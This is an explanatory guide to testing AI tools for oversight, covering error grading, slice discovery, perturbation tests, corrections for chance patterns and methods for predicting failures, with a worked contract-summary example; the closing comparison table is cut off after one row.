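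Translators already have a scheme of this kind, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, which gives each error a category and a severity. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to apply a version of it to 250 difficult texts that three systems had translated into four languages. The model rated 71% of the errors as major, 21% as minor and 8% as critical. Wrong terminology and inaccurate meaning made up 90% of the errors, and style and fluency problems 10%, so anyone who graded these translations by how well they read would have missed most of the errors.

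### Drawing and grading cases

The main sample should be drawn at random from real work, because only a random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the tool goes wrong in use. The cases staff remember are skewed towards strange ones, and a public test set may look nothing like the organisation's own documents.

A random sample will contain few examples of anything rare. If 1% of a company's contracts are in Portuguese, a sample of 600 will include about six. A tool that gets a fifth of Portuguese contracts wrong would still get all six right about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ = 0.26). Testers should therefore add extra cases of rare types, especially where an error would do serious harm.

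Calculating each type's error rate separately, then weighting it by that type's share of the real work, keeps the extra cases from distorting the overall error rate. Suppose 1% of the contracts the tool handles are Portuguese, and it gets 20% of those wrong and 5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 5%, or 5.15%. Pooling 60 Portuguese contracts with 594 others would give 6.4%.

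Experts should write the correct answer, or a list of required points, before they read the tool's version, because a fluent summary makes it easy to overlook what is missing. Having two experts grade some of the same cases independently also helps. If they often disagree, the definition of failure probably needs more work.

The answer key can be wrong too. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) tested a model that labelled Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using the reviewers' star ratings as the key. They looked at the reviews where the model seemed most badly wrong and found that nearly all were mislabelled. One reviewer had called a CD a waste of money but given it at least four stars. It is worth rechecking the key for the worst apparent errors before blaming the tool.

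A test with no errors still leaves some doubt about a tool's true error rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 cases without an error, a true rate of up to about 1% remains plausible. After 60, the limit is about 5%. For six cases the approximation is too rough, and the exact limit is 39%. If a tool makes no errors on 300 contracts but only six are in Portuguese, the test therefore shows little about its error rate on Portuguese contracts.

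### Grouping the errors

A list of errors becomes useful once testers can tell what the errors have in common. A slice is a group of cases that share a describable feature, such as contracts with amendments. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, some of which had learned to look for chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. These models were often wrong about patients without a drain, including those with an untreated collapsed lung.

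The simplest way to find slices is to compare error rates across attributes the organisation already records, such as a contract's type, language, length and office of origin. Programs such as SliceFinder and SliceLine also search combinations of attributes. The method takes little effort and its results are easy to understand, but it cannot find a slice that depends on something nobody recorded. For example, those X-ray models' errors would not stand out if the hospital had not recorded who had a drain.

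Another approach groups cases without such labels. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and similar inputs tend to get similar lists. The Spotlight method looks for a region of these representations where the model does badly. It gives each case a weight

*k* = max(1 − τ*d*², 0)

where *d* is the case's distance from the centre of the region and τ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A computer then adjusts the centre and τ to make the weighted average error as large as possible. The total weight has to stay above a minimum, or the search would settle on a few extreme cases. d'Eon and colleagues set this minimum at 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data.

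On 20,000 Amazon reviews, the first region the method found consisted of Spanish reviews, which the model consistently labelled negative. The model's developers had trained it only on English, and the dataset had no label for language. On photographs of faces, the method picked out side views, young children and faces in shadow. Its results on a question-answering test and a set of chest X-rays were more ambiguous.

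Domino places images and phrases in a shared space, groups cases that are alike in both content and type of error, and describes each group with the phrases closest to it. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested it in 1,235 settings where they already knew of at least one slice, or subset of the data, on which the model did badly. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods did. It missed the rest, so a search of this kind cannot show that a model has no weaknesses.

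Eyuboglu and colleagues built their settings around three common causes of bad slices. The training data may contain few such cases, the model may rely on a shortcut such as the chest drain, or the labels for those cases may be less reliable than usual. Knowing the cause helps because unreliable labels call for better reference labels, while a shortcut may affect cases that look unrelated.

Spotlight requires the model's internal representations, which a customer may not be able to get from a commercial tool. Domino is more practical because it can use representations from a separate model.

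A language model can also read a set of cases and directly propose descriptions of features that might matter. Testers then measure the error rate on cases with each feature. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) warn that explanations from a separate language model have no direct connection to how the tested model works, so they may be inaccurate or carry over the other model's biases. Their method avoids this by using models that first predict features people understand, such as whether a skin lesion is asymmetrical, and then base their answer on those features. Few off-the-shelf tools work this way, so most testers should treat a proposed description as a guess to check.

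People's descriptions need checking as well. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) reports an experiment where people looked at groups of images that slice-finding programs had produced, and different people formed different hypotheses from the same group. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a group, the model did not necessarily do badly on all the images that matched it. It would make sense to have several people describe a group separately and then test each description.

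*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) narrows the person's task. It reports that GPT-5, when asked for a one-word answer, said that Montreal is further north than London. Perhaps the model associates cold places with the north. A program could look for similar questions, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south, which GPT-5 also got wrong. A person would only confirm whether each new error is the same kind as the first.

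In one experiment on online comments, a classifier learned to recognise one slice with 86% accuracy from 250 labelled examples out of about 12,500. The slices came from categories already in the dataset. The classifier needed only a few hundred examples for comments about women or Christians, probably because of the vocabulary in those comments, but it did not improve much on some categories based on readers' reactions even with a thousand.

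A search may produce more groups of cases than anyone has time to examine. Konforti and colleagues rank the groups by how similar their cases are and how consistently the model gives the same wrong answer, and they mark down very small groups. An organisation would also want to consider how serious the errors are, since a small group of misstated liability caps may deserve attention before a large group of clumsy sentences.

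### Searching for failures the sample missed

A random sample mostly contains common cases, so it can miss rare failures. Testers can search for rare failures directly, but human projection, the assumption that models find hard what people find hard, may mislead them about where to look. Xu and colleagues give the example of a model that may handle Baroque music theory well, though it sounds difficult, but may fail on concrete masonry, which sounds ordinary, because of its specialised vocabulary.

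One program for finding topics that are hard to translate uses earlier results to guide its search. It starts with about 3,000 topics and finds a text on one of them. Several systems translate the text, and an automatic grader scores the translations. At each step, the program has a fixed probability of trying a new topic; otherwise, it returns to the topic that has looked hardest so far. A cap on the number of texts per topic keeps it from getting stuck. After about 4,500 texts, the program came very close to finding the ten hardest topics, with 6% of what a full evaluation would require.

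The five hardest topics were all about law, including leasehold estates and the difference between prison and jail. Xu and colleagues used systems from 2025, so newer ones may have different weak topics.

They also found that the search can exploit faults in the grader. When the search relied only on MetricX, one of two automatic graders, the topics it chose scored as increasingly hard on MetricX but slightly easier on the other grader. Such a search may be finding cases that the grader scores wrongly. Averaging the two scores gave topics that were hard on both.

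*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate program that searches for failure modes in language models. It alternates between a broad search for weaknesses in new areas and a local search that tries variations on questions it has already asked.

The program, ProbeLLM, begins with questions from an existing test and collects some that the target model gets wrong. Each becomes a starting point for both kinds of search. From then on, every question the program writes is a branch growing from an earlier one. For each question it records *N*, the number of new questions it has written from that one, and *E*, the number of those that the model failed. To decide where to go next, it calculates a score for each available branch

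*E*/*N* + β√(ln *N*ₚ / *N*)

where *N*ₚ is the count for the question one level up and β sets how much the program favours branches it has rarely tried. The first term is the failure rate so far. The second is large when the program has tried a branch only a few times.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the count one level up is 25. One branch has produced 10 failures in 20 tries and another 2 in 5. The first scores 0.5 + 0.20 = 0.70 and the second 0.4 + 0.40 = 0.80. The program follows the second, because five tries are too few to dismiss it. It uses the same rule to choose between broad and local search, so the balance between them depends on the results of each.

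In a broad step, ProbeLLM groups its earlier questions by topic, takes a typical question from each group and asks a language model to write a new question on a different topic. In a local step, the language model makes a small change to an existing question, such as replacing a name or a property. The language model can search the web and run code to find or check the right answer. The target model then answers the new question, another model compares the answer with the correct one, and ProbeLLM updates the counts along the branch.

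After the search, ProbeLLM groups individual failures into failure modes. A language model describes how each answer was wrong, and ProbeLLM clusters the failures by question and description together. Without the descriptions, the clustering would tend to group questions by subject even where the mistakes were different. To describe a cluster, the language model gets a few typical failures and some from the cluster's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. These pairs help it find where the failure mode stops.

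Huang and colleagues tried this on 12 models, with 100 new questions for each of five existing tests. Error rates ranged from 31% to 90% across models and tests. For four of the models, they also compared the failures found by the existing tests with those found by ProbeLLM. The failures from the existing tests formed two to six clusters, and those from ProbeLLM formed 10 to 19. Each question cost less than 10 cents.

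These error rates do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the program was designed to find failures. Some of the failures may also be false, since only about 94% of the questions had a correct reference answer when people checked them. GPT-5.2 got 29% of its questions wrong in ProbeLLM's tests. If the 6% of questions with incorrect reference answers were spread evenly, they could account for up to a fifth of those errors.

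The number of failure modes is uncertain too. ProbeLLM found five clusters of errors when GPT-5.2 wrote the questions for itself, but ten when either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B wrote them. Testers should therefore use more than one model to write questions, preferably including some unrelated to the tool. For five models that Huang and colleagues examined, between 32% and 51% of the cases fitted no cluster, so a list of failure modes can leave out much of what goes wrong.

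ProbeLLM works only on questions with definite answers, and there is no single correct summary of a contract. A legal department could adapt the idea by testing specific points, such as the notice period or the governing law. It should add whatever it finds to a list of suspected failure modes. It would still need cases from real use to learn how common each one is.

### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test changes a case in a way that should not affect the right answer, to see whether the tool's answer changes. Testers might swap the names of the parties to a contract or attach an unrelated email. If the tool's summary then gives a different notice period, at least one of the two versions is wrong. Testers can see this without knowing the correct notice period, so they can check many documents with little effort. The test will not catch a tool that gives the same wrong answer both times.

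*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) reports a large test of this kind, using 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Every problem had a clean version and a version with an extra passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but changed neither the answer nor the way to reach it. Akimitsu gave both versions to 38 models, with and without a request for an explanation, and ran each combination five times, producing 45,402 graded responses.

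The extra passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59% to 46%. It hurt 37 of the 38 models and barely affected the other. Models that reason at length before answering lost 11.4 points and models without a reasoning mode lost 13.9, but this difference could be chance. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points overall but did not detectably reduce the harm from the passage. A model's accuracy on the clean problems did not predict how much it lost. Among the strongest models, the drop ranged from 2 to 23 points, so an organisation cannot assume a highly rated model will be robust.

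The wrong answers were hard to spot. On the versions that asked for an explanation, the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 58% to 46%. But the models gave explanations almost as often as before, and the answer followed from the written reasoning in 85% of responses, compared with 86% on clean problems. A reviewer who checked only whether the answer followed from the reasoning would notice almost no difference.

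The loss was also greatest on the problems that the models rated easiest. In a separate exercise, each model rated the difficulty of the clean problems without solving them. The passage lowered scores by 17.6 points on the quarter that a model rated easiest, compared with 6.1 on the quarter it rated hardest. Part of this gap arose because models had failed every attempt at 42% of the clean problems they rated hardest, so their results on those could not get worse. When Akimitsu left out problems that a model had rarely solved, the link between rated difficulty and loss became weaker and could have been due to chance.

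The experiment covers only one subject, and its passages were meant to mislead. Office documents also contain irrelevant material that looks relevant, such as superseded drafts, but it may not lower accuracy by the same 12 points. Another language model graded most of the answers, but a second grader agreed with it on 97.6% of a subsample, and accuracy fell more on the answers that a simple rule could grade. These results are good evidence that a model can do well on a standard test and still be easily distracted.

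In a workplace version, the testers should first run each unaltered document several times, because models' answers vary between runs even when nothing changes. Suppose the notice period a model reports differs between two runs on the unaltered contract for 3 contracts in 50, and between a run on the unaltered contract and one on the altered contract for 11 in 50. Only the difference of 8 is evidence that the alteration matters. Experts should also confirm that each alteration leaves the right answer unchanged.

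### Patterns that arise by chance

Searching many groups of cases for high error rates produces false patterns. If an organisation records 20 yes-or-no features of its contracts, it can form 1,350 groups from single features, pairs and triples. Even if the tool's errors were unrelated to these features, a conventional test at the 5% level could flag up to 67 groups on average. Chance has probably also inflated the error rate in the group that stands out most.

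*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a safeguard called JANUS. The testers list the features they want to examine before they look at the errors, and divide the graded cases into a discovery set and a holdout set. On the discovery set, they compare the error rates of cases with and without each feature. They then make decoys by randomly shuffling a feature's yes and no labels among the cases. A decoy has the same number of yeses as the real feature but no connection with the errors, so any difference in error rate it shows is due to chance.

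The decoys help to set a threshold for how large a difference must be. JANUS estimates the share of false patterns among those that pass as

(*L* / *K*) × *D* / *R*

where *L* is the number of real features, *K* the number of decoys, and *R* and *D* are the numbers of real features and decoys that reach the threshold. Suppose there are 10 features and 200 decoys, and a 25-point difference is enough for 6 features and 4 decoys. Four in 200 is 2%, so chance alone would be expected to carry 0.2 of the 10 features over the threshold, and 0.2 / 6 is about 3%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this figure at or below 10%.

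JANUS then uses the holdout set to retest every feature that passes. It reports a feature only if the same group still has the higher error rate, by at least 10 points, and both groups contain enough cases.

Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on a weakness they had built in. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find renewal codes in a set of linked tables, and it got 58 of 160 questions wrong. Its error rate was 65% when finding a project's code took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed this pattern, with a difference of 48 points on the holdout set.

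A separate analysis started with 34 features on a public test of questions about long documents. On the discovery set, 20 of them showed differences of at least 10 points, but only one stood out from the decoys. Its difference shrank from 36 points on the discovery set to 5 on the holdout set. SliceLine had found a group on the same test with a 93% error rate, compared with 51% overall. Someone who saw only the SliceLine result might have reported a major weakness, but JANUS confirmed none of the features it tested.

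Even with this safeguard, JANUS reported at least one pattern in 3% to 9% of simulated audits where no pattern was real. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical correction for testing many features, reported one in less than 2% when combined with the same holdout check. It also selected the same six patterns as JANUS on the renewal-code questions. An organisation with a statistician can therefore use the standard procedure with the holdout check, which matters more than the decoys.

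Small audits also miss real patterns. In simulations with 115 to 160 total cases, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time, and it reached about 80% only when the difference was 36 to 47 points. These simulations assume a model that is wrong 40% of the time outside the slice, and such a high error rate makes differences harder to detect. By the usual formula for comparing two groups, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in error rate from 40% to 50% requires nearly 400 cases per group, while a rise from 2% to 12% requires about 100. Testing many features at once increases both sample sizes. An audit of 150 cases that confirms nothing may therefore have missed moderate weaknesses.

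### A contract-summary tool

Suppose a legal department draws 600 contracts at random from the past year and has lawyers grade a tool's summary of each. They find 30 summaries with a serious error, a rate of 5%. The department then compares error rates across the features it records, and one feature stands out.

| Contracts | Number | Errors | Error rate | Plausible range (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
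| With amendments | 60 | 18 | 30% | about 20% to 43% |
| Without amendments | 540 | 12 | 2.2% | about 1% to 4% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. If the 30 errors were spread at random across the contracts, about three would be in amended ones. The probability of 18 or more is below one in ten billion, so the result would stand out even after a search of thousands of groups. The department still needs a second sample to measure the error rate on contracts that were not used to find the pattern, and to check whether "amended contracts" accurately describes where the model fails.

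The amendments may not be causing the errors. Amended contracts are often longer and older, so the tool might be failing on long documents or poor scans. The second sample should therefore include long contracts without amendments and short ones with them. A perturbation test can also help. A lawyer writes the changes into the main text of some amended contracts, so that the correct summary stays the same. If the tool summarises the merged versions correctly and the originals wrongly, the separate amendment is probably the cause. It would also help to compare the 42 amended contracts that the tool got right with the 18 it got wrong, since the problem may arise only when an amendment replaces an earlier clause.

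Before drawing the new cases, the department writes down what would count as confirmation. It might decide to draw 100 amended contracts and 200 others, none from the first sample, and to treat the finding as confirmed only if the error rate is at least 10 percentage points higher for amended contracts and the plausible ranges for the two rates do not overlap. The lawyers use the same definitions of an amendment and a serious error as before.

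Suppose they find errors in 22 of the 100 amended contracts and 5 of the other 200. The error rates are 22% and 2.5%, with plausible ranges of about 15% to 31% and 1% to 6%, so they add the pattern to the failure map. The map should give the rate as 22% rather than the original 30%, which the department picked out because it was high.

If only 6 of the 100 amended contracts had errors, the pattern would not qualify. The plausible range for their error rate would be about 3% to 13%, which overlaps with the range for the other contracts, but a real difference would still be possible. In that case, the department should list the pattern as unconfirmed and collect more cases.

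The map entry should describe the slice, the kinds of error and their severity, the error rate with its range, and the number of cases. It should also give the version of the tool, since an update may change all of this. The map should also include the contracts without amendments. Their error rate is low, but they accounted for 12 of the 30 errors in the first sample, and the department has found no pattern in those errors.

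## Predicting success on untested cases

A legal department may know from its failure map that its tool gets 22% of amended contracts wrong, but not which ones. It also doesn't know how the tool performs on kinds of document it never tested, such as leases. To choose what to check, an overseer needs to estimate how likely the tool is to succeed on each case. Researchers have tried to estimate this by comparing the demands of a case with the abilities of the tool, by using signals from the model itself, and by training a separate model on the tool's past results.

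### Why an average says little about the next case

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 79.8% on problems from an American mathematics competition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, use this score to show how little an average helps predict success on any single problem. Someone who knows only the average has to give the easiest and hardest problems the same 79.8% chance of being solved.

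A model's average score also depends on the mix of questions. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, answered 62% of one set of 3,785 questions correctly. If the set contained 500 copies of each of its hardest questions, the score would fall below 40% with no change to the model.

The name of a test is not much help either. A smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four tests that all supposedly measure mathematical reasoning. The test with the 59.1% score requires easier reasoning than the one with 61.8%, but it also requires a good deal of scientific knowledge. None of the 20 benchmarks in the main study measured only what its creators claimed. A supplier's "reasoning" score may therefore be a poor guide to how its tool will reason through a lease.

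### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination, which Rabanser and colleagues measured for models' stated confidence, are useful standards for any prediction of success.

Suppose a tool gets eight of ten summaries right. A predictor that gives every summary an 80% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because every summary gets the same chance. Another predictor gives the eight right summaries 99% and the two wrong ones 95%. It is poorly calibrated, because its predictions average about 98% when only 80% of the summaries are right, but it discriminates perfectly, so a lawyer who checks the two lowest-rated summaries finds both errors.

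Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher predicted chance of being right, with ties counting as half. The example has 16 such pairs. The first predictor scores 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and the second scores 1. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bands, such as 90% to 100%, and averages the gap between predicted and actual success across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more cases. The first predictor's error is 0 and the second's is 0.18.

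Most of the AUROC figures below lie between 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose a tool is wrong on one case in ten, and the risk scores for its right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The fifth of cases with the highest risk scores would then contain about a third of the errors at an AUROC of 0.64, about half at 0.75, and just under two thirds at 0.84.

### Matching demands to abilities

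Zhou and colleagues built a system called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, which scores questions and AI systems on the same scales. It starts with 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unusual the question is, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it.

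Volume has its own rubric because a question can be hard without demanding much ability. A model that gets each of ten easy sums right 98% of the time will get all ten right only 82% of the time. Another measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

Each rubric runs from level 0, where the task doesn't need the ability, to level 5+, where it needs a very high level of it. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 could answer a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. The rule is loose, as the Sally–Anne test illustrates. In this test, a child has to work out that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she did not see Anne move it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this might be level 4 for understanding other minds, meaning one person in 1,000 could answer, yet most children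 pass by about age five. The levels are therefore safer to read as rough grades than as measured shares of the population.

The next step is to score all 16,108 questions on 18 rubrics. A person took 30 to 60 minutes to score 50 questions on one rubric, so doing it all by hand would take roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours. GPT-4o did the scoring instead. Five of the researchers also scored a sample and met to settle their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. A question's 18 scores make up its demand profile.

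Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models and drew a success curve for each model on each demand. To isolate a demand such as knowledge of natural science, they looked at one level at a time and kept only the questions where no other demand exceeded that level. At level 3, for example, they left out any question that needed level 4 reasoning. They plotted the success rate at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve, which falls as the demand rises.

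A model's ability is the difficulty level at which its curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science was 4.3. Adding copies of the hardest questions would lower the model's average score but leave its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would stay the same. Since the model fails half the time at level 4.3, an overseer could safely leave it unchecked only at considerably lower levels.

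The 18 abilities make up an ability profile, which anyone can compare with the demand profile of a new task. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give an example with four abilities, where the system has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and the task has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system has more than enough of three abilities but falls two levels short on the second, so they predict failure and name the second ability as the reason. Adding up the numbers would hide this shortfall, since the abilities total 9 and the demands only 5. Users could then find a system with more of the second ability or change the task so that it demands less of it.

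Turning such a comparison into a probability is harder. In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues try a formula that needs no training. For each ability *a* and demand *d*, it calculates

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *d*))

and then combines the results. In the four-ability example, this gives 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their ordinary average is 67%, their geometric mean is 52%, and the lowest is 12%. Only the lowest clearly predicts failure, and using it assumes that strength in one ability can never make up for weakness in another. On the real questions, the best of three versions was a compromise between the geometric mean and the ordinary average, with an AUROC of 0.757.

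A trained assessor, a separate model that predicts whether an AI system will succeed on a particular case, does better because it learns from past results how the demands combine. For each of the 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each forest used the 18 demand levels and unguessability to estimate the probability of success.

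The researchers compared the demand-based assessor with two assessors that worked from the text of the questions. One was a language model with eight billion parameters that they fine-tuned for the purpose. The other used GloVe, an older method that represents each word as a list of numbers. On questions from familiar tasks, the demand-based assessor reached an average AUROC of 0.84, about the same as the fine-tuned model, and its calibration error was 0.01, compared with 0.04 for the fine-tuned model. When the researchers tested on whole tasks left out of the training data, the demand-based assessor scored 0.81, the fine-tuned model 0.79 and the GloVe version 0.74. When they left out whole benchmarks, the demand-based assessor fell to 0.75, with a calibration error of 0.04, and the other two fell much further.

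These results support the central idea that general demands carry over to new material better than the wording of questions does. But an organisation should probably expect less from the method on its own work. GPT-4o's accuracy on the 20 benchmarks ranged from 27% to 99%, so an assessor could get part of its score by telling hard benchmarks from easy ones. An assessor given only atypicality, volume and unguessability still scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. Those three inputs describe a question's form more than the ability it calls for, and ten thousand contracts put through one summary tool would differ much less in form than the 20 benchmarks do.

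The researchers also chose questions that a computer could grade, which excluded tasks that call for long passages or allow several valid answers, such as summarizing a contract. The newest of the 15 models date from around the start of 2025, and the best ones already often succeeded at level 5. Their highest ability scores come from extending the curves beyond the questions' range of difficulty. Current models are much stronger, so testers would need harder questions to profile them properly.

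Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the predictions are about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which is not the percentage of predictions that were right and was measured on familiar tasks, not new ones.

### Applying profiles to office work

Few organisations have thousands of past tasks ready for scoring with rubrics. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) offer a questionnaire-based substitute in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. The team, mostly at Cambridge and supported by the consulting firm Accenture, profiled six AI systems from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-nano. They used 19,535 benchmark questions with demand scores to estimate each system's level on eight broad abilities, such as language, factual memory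 and planning.

They then asked employees about their work. The 410 people in the final sample came from six fields, including warehousing and administration. Each chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 that included problem solving, checking and building rapport. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper, picked the five capabilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those capabilities.

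The questionnaire asked employees what their work involves, not whether AI could do it. Prunty and colleagues argue that employees cannot easily predict how an opaque and unhumanlike system will perform, and that the next release may make any forecast out of date. Employees do know their own work, which changes more slowly, and their answers can also apply to systems that do not exist yet. This approach avoids the most direct form of human projection, but some projection remains because employees describe what a job demands of a person. For example, a programmer may rely on planning where a model relies on recognising patterns. People also tend to overlook abilities they use without thinking, such as keeping track of where things are.

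To score a system's suitability for an activity, Prunty and colleagues take a weighted average of its abilities on a logarithmic scale:

log suitability = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …

Here *c* is the system's level on an ability and *w* is that ability's share of the points. The weights show how much each ability matters relative to the others, but not what level of each the work requires. Suppose employees give planning 60 points and language 40, both for scheduling a team meeting and for moving a factory. A system with level 2 planning and level 4 language scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 on both tasks. If the meeting requires level 1 planning and the factory move requires level 4, the system has enough planning ability for the meeting but far too little for the move. The score doesn't reflect this difference because nobody supplied the required levels.

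Prunty and colleagues therefore present the scores as a way to choose which tasks to try first, and say they do not replace a pilot. The scores are limited even for that purpose, because they distinguished systems better than tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities because employees gave most of their points to much the same abilities for every activity. The lowest ability scores, which were for understanding objects and what can be done with them, were also the hardest to separate statistically from the others.

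The method recovered the relative strengths of 20 simulated systems well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values. But the simulation and the estimation used the same assumptions about how abilities combine, so the simulation could not test them. Prunty and colleagues have yet to compare the scores with how well AI systems do real work.

### Signals from the model itself

Asking a model how sure it is takes little effort, but the answer may not help an overseer find errors. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, some of the newest models had become worse at giving their failures lower confidence ratings than their successes on general assistant tasks. In Akimitsu's economics experiment, distracting text harmed performance most on the problems that models had rated easiest.

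Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study by Schellaert and colleagues in which outside assessors also predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did, across more than 100 tasks. They also cite work by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people could not reliably tell from a model's explanation whether a statement was correct, even when the model's internal probabilities were well calibrated. A model may therefore contain useful information about its errors that is missing from what it writes.

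Another signal is agreement between repeated answers. A lawyer might have the tool extract the notice period from a contract five times. If it gives 30 days four times and 60 days once, the contract is worth checking. Comparing specific facts works better than comparing whole summaries, because summaries will differ in wording even when their content is the same.

More repeat runs make an inconsistent error easier to detect. Suppose a model gives the same wrong notice period on 40% of runs and the right one on the rest. Two runs will disagree 48% of the time, while five runs will include at least one disagreement 91% of the time. If the model is wrong on only 5% of runs, five runs will reveal a disagreement just 23% of the time. If it overlooks the amendment on every run, the answers will all agree and all be wrong. Comparing runs can therefore detect unstable errors, which are common given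 how much models vary between runs, but not stable ones. Repeating runs also multiplies the cost of using the tool.

Probes are meant to read the information inside a model more directly. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) waited until a model had read a question but not yet written the first word of its answer, then recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They also recorded whether each answer was right. They then trained a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, to predict success from the activations alone.

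On mathematics problems, the probe for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had an AUROC of 0.78 when the model reasoned briefly, compared with 0.68 for a predictor that used only the words of the question. With the longest reasoning, the model solved 92.0% of the problems instead of 86.6%, but the AUROC fell to 0.64 for the probe and 0.58 for the word-based predictor. One possible reason is that when the model reasons at length, much of what determines whether it succeeds happens after the probe's measurement.

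A more flexible probe reached 0.76 with the longest reasoning but only 0.67 with a medium amount. The dip has no obvious cause, and a model that rarely fails gives the probe few failures to learn from, so chance may explain part of these differences. The decline is still a concern for overseers because many current models reason at length by default.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on school students' results. Linear probes on the same activations estimated how hard a problem was for the students (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than how often the model would solve it (0.40 to 0.64). The activations evidently represent what people find hard more clearly than what the model will get wrong. Even so, the probe's estimates of the model's success predicted its failures better than the student ratings did, and the estimates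 and ratings diverged further as the model reasoned for longer.

Probes take little computation to run once trained. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to send each problem to a suitable model, and on one mathematics test this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, which customers who use a commercial model over the internet do not have, so the supplier would have to build it. The tests also covered only mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

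### Assessors trained on past results

An assessor can predict whether the tool will succeed on a case before the tool runs, without access to the model's internals. It needs only a record of what earlier cases were like and whether the tool got them right. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a small language model, trained on such a record, identified nearly half of a larger model's failures in advance. That result is promising, but its practical value depends on how many good answers the small model would also have rejected.

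Training and testing the demand-based assessor took about four seconds per language model on a laptop processor, once the demand levels were available. The fine-tuned language model took around 300 hours on a graphics processor. The demand-based assessor also needs a language model to score every new case on each rubric before it can make a prediction. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, could replace GPT-4o in this step because it scored the questions about as well. Using a much smaller model made the predictions moderately worse.

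For most organisations, the greater burden is the experts' time. The legal department in the earlier example graded 600 summaries and found 30 serious errors. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have at least ten errors for every feature in a predictive model, so 30 errors would support about three features, perhaps amendments, length and scan quality. An assessor with 19 inputs would mostly learn chance patterns in the sample.

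An assessor can use fewer inputs without losing much accuracy. With the six most useful of its 19 measures, the demand-based assessor still scored 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks. The most useful measures differed between model families, though, so a department could not simply copy the list used for someone else's tool.

It is less clear how well results from other models can substitute for results from the model in use. Zhou and colleagues trained one assessor on the results of all 15 language models together, and it did about as well as assessors trained on each model separately, despite having 15 times as much data. They also cite work by Pacchiardi and colleagues, who used other models' results to reduce the number of cases a new model had to attempt. After a supplier's update, an old assessor may be a useful starting point, but the department would have to check it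 against results from the updated model before relying on it.

Assessors also differ in how well an overseer can understand them. If an assessor uses three familiar features, the overseer can see that it rated a contract high-risk because the contract is long and has two amendments. With the demand-based version, the overseer can see a high demand for legal knowledge, but a random forest combines its inputs in ways that are hard to follow. A fine-tuned language model gives only a number, so the overseer cannot easily tell if it relies on wording that happened to go with errors in the training data.

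### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Main cost | Access needed | What an overseer can understand | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing profiles | A large scored test for each system, then scoring each new case | Ordinary use of the tool | Which ability falls short | Can cover new kinds of task, if the rubrics fit them |
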